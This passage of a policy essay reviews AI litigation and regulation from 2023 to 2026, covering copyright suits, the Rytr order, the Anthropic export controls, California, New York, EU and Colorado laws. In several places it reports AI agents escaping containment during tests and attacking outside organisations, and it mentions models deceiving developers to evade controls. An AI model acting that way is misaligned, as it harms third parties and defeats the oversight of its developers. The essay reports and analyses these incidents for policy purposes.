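Solow-Niederman worried that concentrating cases in a few places would make the results too uniform. Jamison and Chelle (2026), in *America’s AI Rules Are Being Written in Courtrooms*, also found many of the cases in California and New York. But two judges in the same district, ruling within a week of each other, disagreed about the most important issue. Consolidating cases before one judge is a stronger reason to worry. Judge Sidney Stein in New York is handling the pretrial stages of many suits against OpenAI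 together, including suits by newspapers and novelists, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Copyright Suit Consolidation Portends Consistency, Risk* explains. A mistake by him would affect them all, at least until an appeal.

She also proposed more litigation as a remedy, so that no single early case would dominate. *Copyright Suits v. AI Cos* (2026), a map kept by the AI litigation blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World, listed 138 American copyright suits against AI companies by late August 2026, up from 97 five months earlier. The blog counts each filing separately even if a court later combines several, so the number of distinct disputes is smaller. Courts have decided cases much more slowly than plaintiffs have filed them.

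### The New York Times and the cost of delay

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, alleging that they had copied its articles to train their models. By May 2026 the court's list of filings and orders had more than 1,300 entries, and Wilf-Townsend (2026) complained in *Don’t Count on Courts to Rein In Unregulated AI* that the case was nowhere near its end. In September the companies and five news organisations asked the judge to decide the main issues without a trial. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) was entry number 1,496. The last briefs were due on 6 November, and at the start of that month the judge had not yet ruled.

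The case has forced the parties to disclose a great deal of information. By March 2026, they had taken more than 180 depositions and exchanged over a million documents. That month a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to hand over parts of its president's journal and 88 million records of its models' output, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). No regulator described so far in this history of AI has obtained similar information through a voluntary promise.

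Most of that material went to the other side's lawyers, however, and the public has seen little of it. PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case* reports that traffic figures and revenue comparisons were redacted from the public versions of the September filings. The unredacted text did not give outsiders a shared set of facts. OpenAI stressed that a search of 20 million chat logs had turned up 24 word-for-word reproductions, while the publishers stressed that the companies had taken 10.8 million articles. Both figures could be correct, because the first concerns a model's output and the second its input. A regulator hoping to learn from lawsuits would need a right to see the sealed evidence.

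Stein confined the authors' claims to models from GPT-3 to GPT-4o Mini, according to Particle News' *Judge Lets Authors’ Download and Output Claims Proceed Against OpenAI*. That limit makes the case manageable, but OpenAI has since released several newer generations, so a judgment will formally concern products that few people still use.

Wilf-Townsend argues that delay has also favoured the developers, because judges become less willing to declare an industry's methods illegal as the country comes to depend on it more. He calculates that the 2026 investment plans of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft would together rank as the world's 25th largest national economy. In a statement to the court supporting OpenAI's position, the United States (2026) made a similar point, warning that restricting language models through a misreading of fair use would obstruct scientific progress and hinder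 American prosperity. It cited a mathematical result that an OpenAI model produced after the Times sued.

This is the judicial version of Wansley's entrenchment, and it is plausible but will be hard to prove. OpenAI could win simply because older fair use decisions already favoured it, such as the one that let Google scan whole libraries to build a search tool. Wilf-Townsend himself tends to hope that training turns out to be fair use. But delay has clearly made a ruling against the developers more disruptive. As Solow-Niederman explained, a developer cannot just delete one newspaper's articles from a finished model, and may have to train the model again. A judge who thought the copying unlawful would have to choose between leaving the model in use, perhaps with damages, and ordering a very expensive remedy.

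### Chatbots that defame or harm

In 2023 a journalist asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit and received a false statement that Mark Walters, a radio host, had been accused of embezzling money. Walters sued OpenAI for libel. According to Jamison and Chelle, a Georgia court ruled for the company in May 2025, relying on the context, ChatGPT's warnings that it makes mistakes, and the absence of what libel law calls actual malice. The journalist had not believed the accusation and never published it.

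This makes Walters a poor guide to more serious cases. If someone lost a job because an employer believed a chatbot's false statement, the injury would be real and the employer would have been deceived. The decision does not bind other courts, but a developer could still wrongly conclude from it that a printed warning is enough. The case also yielded disappointingly little information. When OpenAI tried to move it to federal court, the judge asked the company to identify the members of its corporate entities. OpenAI then withdrew its request to move the case and went back to state court.

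In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Google and Character Technologies, the developer of Character.AI. Her 14-year-old son had died by suicide that February after months of conversations with a chatbot on the app. The companies argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output as speech. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let most of Garcia's claims go ahead and was not prepared to treat the output as speech at that stage. The judge allowed product liability claims about the app's design, such as its lack of reliable age checks, but did not decide whether a company could be liable for ideas that a chatbot expressed.

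That ruling was careful and narrow, and it had effects well before any trial. Character.AI stopped letting under-18s hold open-ended conversations with its chatbots in late 2025, and California passed a law on companion chatbots. Garcia's suit was only one influence, since other families were suing too and the press covered the deaths widely. Still, her suit is good evidence for Solow-Niederman's view that lawsuits can put a problem on the agenda. Copyright suits have been less successful at this. Congress has held hearings about AI training but passed no law on it.

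In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families, so no appeals court will decide in her case whether a chatbot's output is speech.

### The questions that never reach a ruling

Settling helps people who need money or want a painful case to end. But a developer that expects many similar lawsuits can settle the cases where the facts are against it and keep fighting the rest. Over time, the recorded decisions will then look more favourable to developers than the disputes as a whole were.

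Anthropic had a strong incentive to settle Bartz. American law allows damages of up to $150,000 for each work deliberately infringed, and the case covered almost half a million books, so the maximum was over $70 billion. In September 2025 the company agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, and Mills reports that the settlement won approval in July 2026. No appeals court reviewed Alsup's ruling, including the part that favoured AI training. Anthropic could afford the settlement because its annualised revenue had reached $9 billion by the end of 2025. Ross could not afford to wait, and would have gained little from winning in 2026.

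Settlements can also influence how later courts rule. By August 2026, two of the three record companies suing Uncharted Labs, which makes the AI music generator Udio, had settled, as had one of the three suing its rival Suno. Such deals often include licences to train on the companies' music. Some judges may count lost licence fees as market harm, and it is easier to show that a market for licences exists once companies have started buying them. Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence* predicts that courts will differ on whether to count these fees, and Alsup had refused to count them for training. But if the licensing argument succeeds, private contracts will have affected the answer to a question that judges left open. That industry practice would favour copyright owners and large developers that can pay for licences over start-ups that can't.

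Even a settlement with a regulator can be mistaken for a ruling. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's case against iTutorGroup, whose software rejected older job applicants, ended in a settlement, so no court ruled on whether employers remain responsible for their tools. Jamison and Chelle nonetheless cite the case as a clear message that they do, which the commission certainly believed. The case was also unusually easy because the company had programmed the software to reject people above a certain age, and few AI systems discriminate so openly.

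Other lawsuits fail at the start for lack of standing. To sue in federal court, a person must have a concrete injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. Programmers sued GitHub over its AI coding assistant in 2022, and the judge dismissed their privacy claims in 2023 because they had not identified the private information at stake. Copyright owners can establish standing more easily because they can point to a particular book or article. They can also expect damages large enough to attract lawyers, which helps explain why copyright dominates the early law of AI.

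It is hardest to sue over the harms that most need an early decision. If a developer releases a model that slightly raises the chance of a deadly epidemic, nobody has yet been injured, and a court will usually regard the danger as too speculative for a lawsuit. If chatbots make millions of children slightly worse at reading, each child has lost a little and would struggle to prove the cause. After a catastrophe, many people would have standing to sue, but it would be too late to prevent it. The break-in by an AI agent suits a court much better, because a company that has lost data can show what happened and what it cost. Regulating AI through lawsuits will therefore address the largest risks far less than it addresses copied books and stolen files.

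### Whether the courts have kept the question open

Jamison and Chelle, like Dickinson, prefer to let courts adapt general law to new technology. They think this avoids writing early guesses into a statute, but admit that it is slow and expensive and leaves businesses with a patchwork of rulings.

Their defence fits the decisions fairly well. Bibas changed his mind before his first view could bind anyone, and Chhabria could reject Alsup's reasoning two days after Alsup published it. If Congress had passed a law on AI training in 2023, it might have written it for chatbots that sometimes repeated articles word for word, and the law might have worked poorly for systems that do paid work by themselves. Courts have also avoided a general theory of what AI is. According to Morrison Foerster's *AI Trends for 2026 Copyright Litigation* (2026), judges were moving towards agreement that training a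 general-purpose model is highly transformative, but remained sharply divided on other issues.

But while the courts were still learning, developers trained one generation of models after another on material whose legal status was uncertain, and customers built businesses on the results. This made the practice harder to reverse, even though the law stayed flexible. Wilf-Townsend points out that uncertainty can also hold AI back, for instance if a hospital avoids a useful tool because nobody can say who would be liable for its mistakes. Either way, judges don't choose the effect, which depends on what people do while they wait.

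Courts can move faster when the law gives them a reason to. In 2026 a federal judge quickly blocked the Defense Department's attempt to label Anthropic a supply chain risk because the company had asked for a preliminary injunction, which protects a party while a case continues. Wilf-Townsend wants judges to give speed more weight in ordinary AI cases too, even if they know less when they rule. He also recommends that legislatures set clear liability rules or create safe harbours, which protect firms that meet stated conditions. With a safe harbour for developers that confine and monitor their agents, developers could find out what was expected of them before an agent escaped, and courts would be left to judge the unusual break-ins.

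## What AI regulators have done since 2023

Since 2023, several regulators and legislatures have tried to specify what AI developers may do. Some dealt with one company at a time, some required a few large developers to disclose more, and the European Union wrote a single law for nearly every use of AI.

### The ban on Rytr's review writer

Rytr, a small Delaware company, sold a writing assistant with 43 tools for drafting text such as emails, blog posts and song lyrics. From April 2021, one of the tools generated customer reviews. A user entered a few keywords or a product's name and chose a tone, and the tool often added details the user had not supplied. Subscribers paying $29 a month could generate unlimited reviews.

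In September 2024, the FTC accused Rytr of an unfair practice and of giving its customers the means to deceive people. According to *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* (Holyoak, 2024), the complaint alleged that 24 subscribers had each generated more than 10,000 reviews, but it did not identify any that had been posted. Rytr, which had already dropped the review tool, settled. The settlement barred it for 20 years from selling any service advertised as generating customer reviews, even to people who wanted help writing an honest one (Federal Register, *Rytr LLC; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment*, 2024).

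In Sunstein's terms, the order was narrow but fairly deep. It named one firm, but its reasoning applied to many more. Ferguson (2024) objected in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* that someone could also use pencils, printers and smartphones to write a false review, so on the FTC's theory the makers of those products would be breaking the law too. Holyoak added that other companies follow settlements closely and may change their products for fear of being next. Paul Lekas, of a software trade association, thought the FTC had never before used this theory against a product with honest uses.

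The dissenters were right about the legal theory but read the facts too favorably to Rytr. Ferguson accepted that a supplier breaks the law if it knows, or has reason to know, that a customer will use its product to deceive. Few people could honestly review 10,000 products, so the FTC could have argued that the 24 accounts generating reviews on that scale gave Rytr reason to know, and ordered it to watch for such customers. That would have been a shallower decision from which other developers could have learned something practical.

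The Rytr order lasted about a year. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told the FTC to review its past orders and, where appropriate, change or cancel any that unduly burdened AI innovation. In December 2025 the agency cancelled the Rytr order, its first action under the plan, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order*. By then Ferguson was chairman, and the commission had only one other member. FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* says that the complaint had never described a violation, so the ban could not be protecting anyone. The agency changed its policy because its membership had changed. The new order cites no new evidence about fake reviews and largely follows the two dissents.

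The FTC kept its broader rule against fake reviews, which it had also adopted in 2024, after public comment. When it cancelled the Rytr order, it wrote to companies reminding them to obey that rule. Fox Rothschild's *FTC Dismissal of Settlement With AI Company Signals Shift in Enforcement Focus* (2026) interprets this as a move from policing tools to policing what people do with them. The rule applies to the whole economy, but hardly anyone disputes its rationale, that businesses should not publish fake reviews. Its survival supports Deacon's point that a policy made in a single case is weaker than a regulation, though one example can't show how often that matters.

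### Washington and the frontier models

Since 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI have voluntarily let a US government institute test their models before release, and other developers later did the same, according to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new Mythos model had powerful hacking abilities. The White House, which had promised to keep government out of the industry's way, then began to take a closer interest.

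On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. In it, the administration still boasted of refusing to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation" (White House, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). But according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, the order gave three agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities, decide what result would make a model a "covered frontier model", and design a voluntary framework. Under this framework, developers would give the government access to covered models up to 30 days before release.

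The order stated that it did not authorise mandatory licensing. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* points out that the order nevertheless created a government test of whether a model has become dangerous, which a licensing system would need.

Ten days later the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter, a step that Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls unprecedented. The letter, which the government did not publish, required Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreigner, including foreigners on its own staff, access to its Mythos or Fable models. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, Anthropic said officials were worried about reported ways of bypassing the models' safety controls.

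Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, as Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported for Reuters. The government then allowed some trusted organisations to use them. On 30 June it lifted the controls entirely, and Fable was available again the next day.

On 26 June OpenAI announced that, at the government's request, it would at first release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, whose names it had given the government. OpenAI said such a process should not become "the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

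In August officials reportedly finished the voluntary framework but did not release it. Adam Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, argued that officials now decide which standards frontier models must meet, who gets early access and when the public may have them. His October article for the legal site Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions* (2026), repeated that description and noted that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered or who had been allowed to read it.

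Conner works for a left-leaning think tank, but some on the right agreed. In June, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had already described the result as involuntary preapproval. The label seems fair in practice, since OpenAI had just seen what happened to a competitor. The difference still matters in law, because OpenAI could have refused, and the government would then have had to find legal authority to stop it. Writing about the June order, Just Security argued that courts would quickly block a permit system with no plausible basis in statute.

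### Narrow decisions without reasons

These decisions were narrow by most definitions, since officials dealt with one developer at a time and wrote no general code. The episode is therefore a test of whether narrow rulings still have the advantages Sunstein claimed for them when nobody publishes the reasons.

The government still acted within days. An official told Congress in July that no other agency had reviewed the decision on Anthropic and that the law did not require such a review, according to S&P Global (2026). The decision was also easy to undo. If it was a mistake, Anthropic's customers lost the models for less than three weeks, while a mistaken statute might have lasted for years.

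But the harm from a mistake spread beyond the case at hand. A letter about foreigners also cut off every American user. The burden of making decisions also moved from the government to the companies. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) called the result a "shadow AI policy" in which firms had to follow personalities and politics as much as rules. Some in the industry began to miss the Biden administration's approach, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026).

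The other advantages depend on the government publishing its framework and its reasons. Voters and legislators can hardly debate a framework they have not seen, and companies learn little about the next case from a decision without reasons. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported that it was unclear what Anthropic had changed or promised to get the controls lifted. Other developers therefore could not tell whether to improve their safety controls, verify their users' nationality or build closer ties with cabinet members.

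Deacon's defence of case-by-case policy rests partly on an agency's duty to give reasons. That duty was largely missing here because Congress has exempted most export control decisions from the usual requirements for public procedure and court review. The deference to an agency's informed discretion in Chenery II therefore offers little support for what happened in June 2026. A court or competitor would need to know what standard officials applied to check whether they treated Anthropic and OpenAI alike.

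Some secrecy is defensible, because an official who explains exactly how to bypass a model's safety controls helps the people who want to do it. This justifies withholding the method, and perhaps the details of the test, for a while, but it does not justify hiding which kinds of model the framework covers, how long a review may take or how a company can appeal.

Without stated reasons, it is also hard to rule out a bad motive. The administration had been fighting Anthropic for months over the military's use of its models. A comment in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* raised the suspicion that officials wanted to hurt a company they disliked, and called the result an arbitrary form of licensing imposed after release. Conner acknowledged that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. Anthropic believes the government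 should be able to block unsafe releases. The decision may well have been right, but outsiders have almost no way of finding out.

The legal basis is also doubtful. Export controls normally cover the transfer of goods, software or technical information. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) notes that the Commerce Department applied them to the mere use of a model. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog called this use of export controls strained, and added that in May 2025 the administration had itself withdrawn a Biden-era rule that would have created a category for model weights. Because the government lifted the controls before any court ruled on them, the next developer to receive such a letter will face the same uncertainty.

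Conner wants Congress to give the president a clear but temporary power to restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure and access to the courts. This would keep most of the speed seen in June 2026. Officials could still decide narrowly, acting against one model at a time, but under a general law that set out publicly when they could do so.

### Disclosure laws in California and New York

California chose a broader but milder approach. Its law SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 calculations. Its heaviest duties apply only to the handful of these developers whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million.

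A large developer must publish and follow a framework explaining how it deals with catastrophic risks, meaning those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage in one incident. It must also send the state summaries of its assessments of the risks from using its models internally. All developers above the computing threshold must publish a report when they release a new model, and must tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. The law protects employees who report such dangers.

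SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down and barred them from releasing one that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. SB 53 kept a similar computing threshold but dropped both requirements. The legislature relaxed the requirements more than it narrowed their scope, which is roughly what Casper and colleagues recommend when evidence is scarce.

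New York's law developed similarly. The version of the RAISE Act that its legislature passed in June 2025 would also have forbidden releases that created an unreasonable risk of serious harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after legislators agreed to bring it much closer to California's law. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and a new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee them. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

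Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 before it passed, while several technology trade groups opposed it and asked for a national standard instead. OpenAI suggested that California accept compliance with federal or European arrangements in place of compliance with its own rules. Both companies gave the final New York law some support, although a political group whose backers included OpenAI's president tried to defeat Alex Bores, one of the law's sponsors. Safety campaigners mostly welcomed the two laws but had wanted them to go further. The federal government generally opposes such laws, and in December 2025 President Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state laws on AI.

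SB 53's duty to report incidents has a gap that matters for AI agents. A loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it kills or injures someone. A model deceiving its developer to evade controls also counts, but only if this happens outside tests designed to provoke such behaviour and shows that the risk of catastrophe has materially increased. A developer might therefore not have to tell the state about an agent that broke into another company's network during a test and stole data. Legislators probably wanted to spare officials from many minor reports, but regulators need evidence of small break-ins before a large one happens.

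After agents at two developers escaped from tests in the summer of 2026, Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research group, said that companies' voluntary reports had not been enough. Arnold called for mandatory incident reporting and a power to investigate. California already requires incident reporting, so amending one definition in its law would achieve much of what Arnold wants there.

It is too early to say whether either law makes AI safer. California's first public summary of incident reports is not due until 2027, and New York has received no reports. A low number of reports would be hard to interpret, since it could mean that few incidents occurred or that developers interpreted the definition of an incident narrowly.

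### Europe's broad law and the escaped agents

The EU's AI Act is the widest decision any government has made about AI. It sorts uses of AI into four classes:

- It bans a few uses outright, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour. These bans have applied since February 2025.
- High-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, carry duties on data quality, documentation and human oversight.
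- Some uses require openness, so a chatbot must usually make clear that it is not a person.
- Everything else, such as a spam filter, carries almost no duties.

General-purpose models have separate rules because nobody knows in advance what people will use them for. The act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 calculations to train it, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer of such a model must test it, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. Those duties began in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can now demand information, evaluate models, restrict their sale and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

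The deadlines for high-risk uses have moved to December 2027 and August 2028. In July 2025, more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, had asked for a two-year pause because the standards they needed were not ready. Digital rights groups opposed the delay, fearing it would weaken protection for people judged by AI systems. Both had a point, since companies cannot easily comply with unwritten standards, and better standards in 2028 would not help an applicant rejected by a biased system in 2027.

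The act's enforcers faced their first hard case almost immediately. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had escaped a test and broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. According to a Euronews report described by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. A regulator that relied on voluntary cooperation could not have demanded more.

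The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said the first requests had gone to the providers of the most advanced models around the world. The questions concern security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. Asking all of these providers is sensible, given Schauer's worry about unrepresentative cases.

On 4 December Bloomberg reported that formal investigations could open that month or in January. The Commission said it was still assessing OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*), so it has not yet formally accused either company of anything.

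The companies may have a good defence, because the act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market, and both break-ins happened during tests. Several lawyers concluded in October that the act therefore could not apply to the break-ins. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents might still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

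The text of the act offers some support to each side. The exemption excludes "testing in real world conditions", which could describe tests in which a real company was hacked. But the act defines such testing as a planned trial outside the laboratory, and OpenAI and Anthropic had meant to keep their agents inside. The Commission can also cite the duty to assess systemic risks from a model's "development", which would mean little if everything before release were exempt. The answer may depend on whether the models were already on sale in some form when the tests took place.

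If the companies are right, the world's broadest AI law does not cover the most capable models at a stage when they have already attacked outsiders. If the Commission is right, its decision about two firms will establish that the EU can examine every developer's internal tests. A single case would then settle a very wide question that legislators could have settled in one sentence when they wrote the exemption.

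The EU sent its first formal requests about three months after OpenAI's disclosure. It could act this quickly because the law already existed. But by early December the AI Office had held its powers for only four months, and it has not yet decided a case against a frontier developer, so it is too early to judge whether it will use those powers well.

### Colorado's law that never took effect

In May 2024 Colorado became the first American state to pass a comprehensive AI law. It required developers and users of "high-risk" systems, those that help decide things like who gets a job or a loan, to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Users also had to assess the systems' effects every year. Governor Jared Polis signed the law with open reservations and asked legislators to improve it before it took effect.

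Colorado's AI law was due to take effect in February 2026, but legislators postponed it to 30 June. Companies complained that it covered too much, cost too much and left them unsure how to comply, according to the privacy law blog Byte Back (2026). xAI sued to stop it. On 14 May 2026, less than two months before the law was due to take effect, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that had broad bipartisan support.

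Colorado's new law drops the duty of care and the annual assessments. Companies must instead keep records and tell people when automated tools materially influence important decisions about them, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. The attorney general can seek up to $20,000 per violation. The new law differs from the old one mainly in requiring less of companies. It is often called narrower, and its definitions are tighter, but it still covers many industries.

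Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* notes that the new law requires the attorney general to write detailed rules, which the old law only allowed. The rules should eventually make the law clearer, but writing them adds a further delay. The new law is due to start on 1 January 2027, but a court has suspended its enforcement too. According to LawFuel, the suspension lasts until the court rules on a request that xAI will make only after the state finishes its rules.

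During the two years of waiting, Colorado learned a good deal about who disliked its law but very little about AI. No company had to carry out an annual assessment under the law, so nobody knows what the assessments would have cost or whether they would have caught a biased hiring tool. The state could have used the delay better, for example by applying the duties to large employers first and comparing what they found with what the critics had predicted.

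One government's delay can also give others a reason to wait, even if none of them has learned anything new. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) lists the EU's decision to postpone its own act among the signs of growing concern about overregulation at the time of Colorado's retreat.

### The choices compared

Several entries in the table below are provisional. The New York law and Colorado's replacement are not yet in force, the federal framework is still secret, and California and the EU have had less than a year to enforce their rules on frontier developers.

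| Measure | Scope | Timing | Stringency | Binding force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTC order against Rytr | One firm, on a theory that could reach many tools | Over three years after the tool appeared | 20-year ban on one kind of product, no fine | Full, for about a year |
| US export controls on Anthropic | Two models, but in effect all their users | After release | Severe | Full, for less than three weeks |
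| US framework for frontier models | The most capable models, with a secret threshold | Before each release | Early government access, sometimes a delayed launch | Voluntary on paper |
| California's SB 53 | A few developers of very large models | In force since January 2026 | Light, mainly disclosure | Full |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same developers | Due in January 2027 | Light, with faster incident reports | Full once in force |
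| EU AI Act | Nearly all uses of AI, and general-purpose models | Proposed in 2021, with duties starting in stages until 2028 | From almost nothing to outright bans | Full, but its reach over testing is disputed |
| Colorado's 2024 act | Important decisions about people in many industries | Passed early, postponed, then replaced | Moderate | None, because it never took effect |
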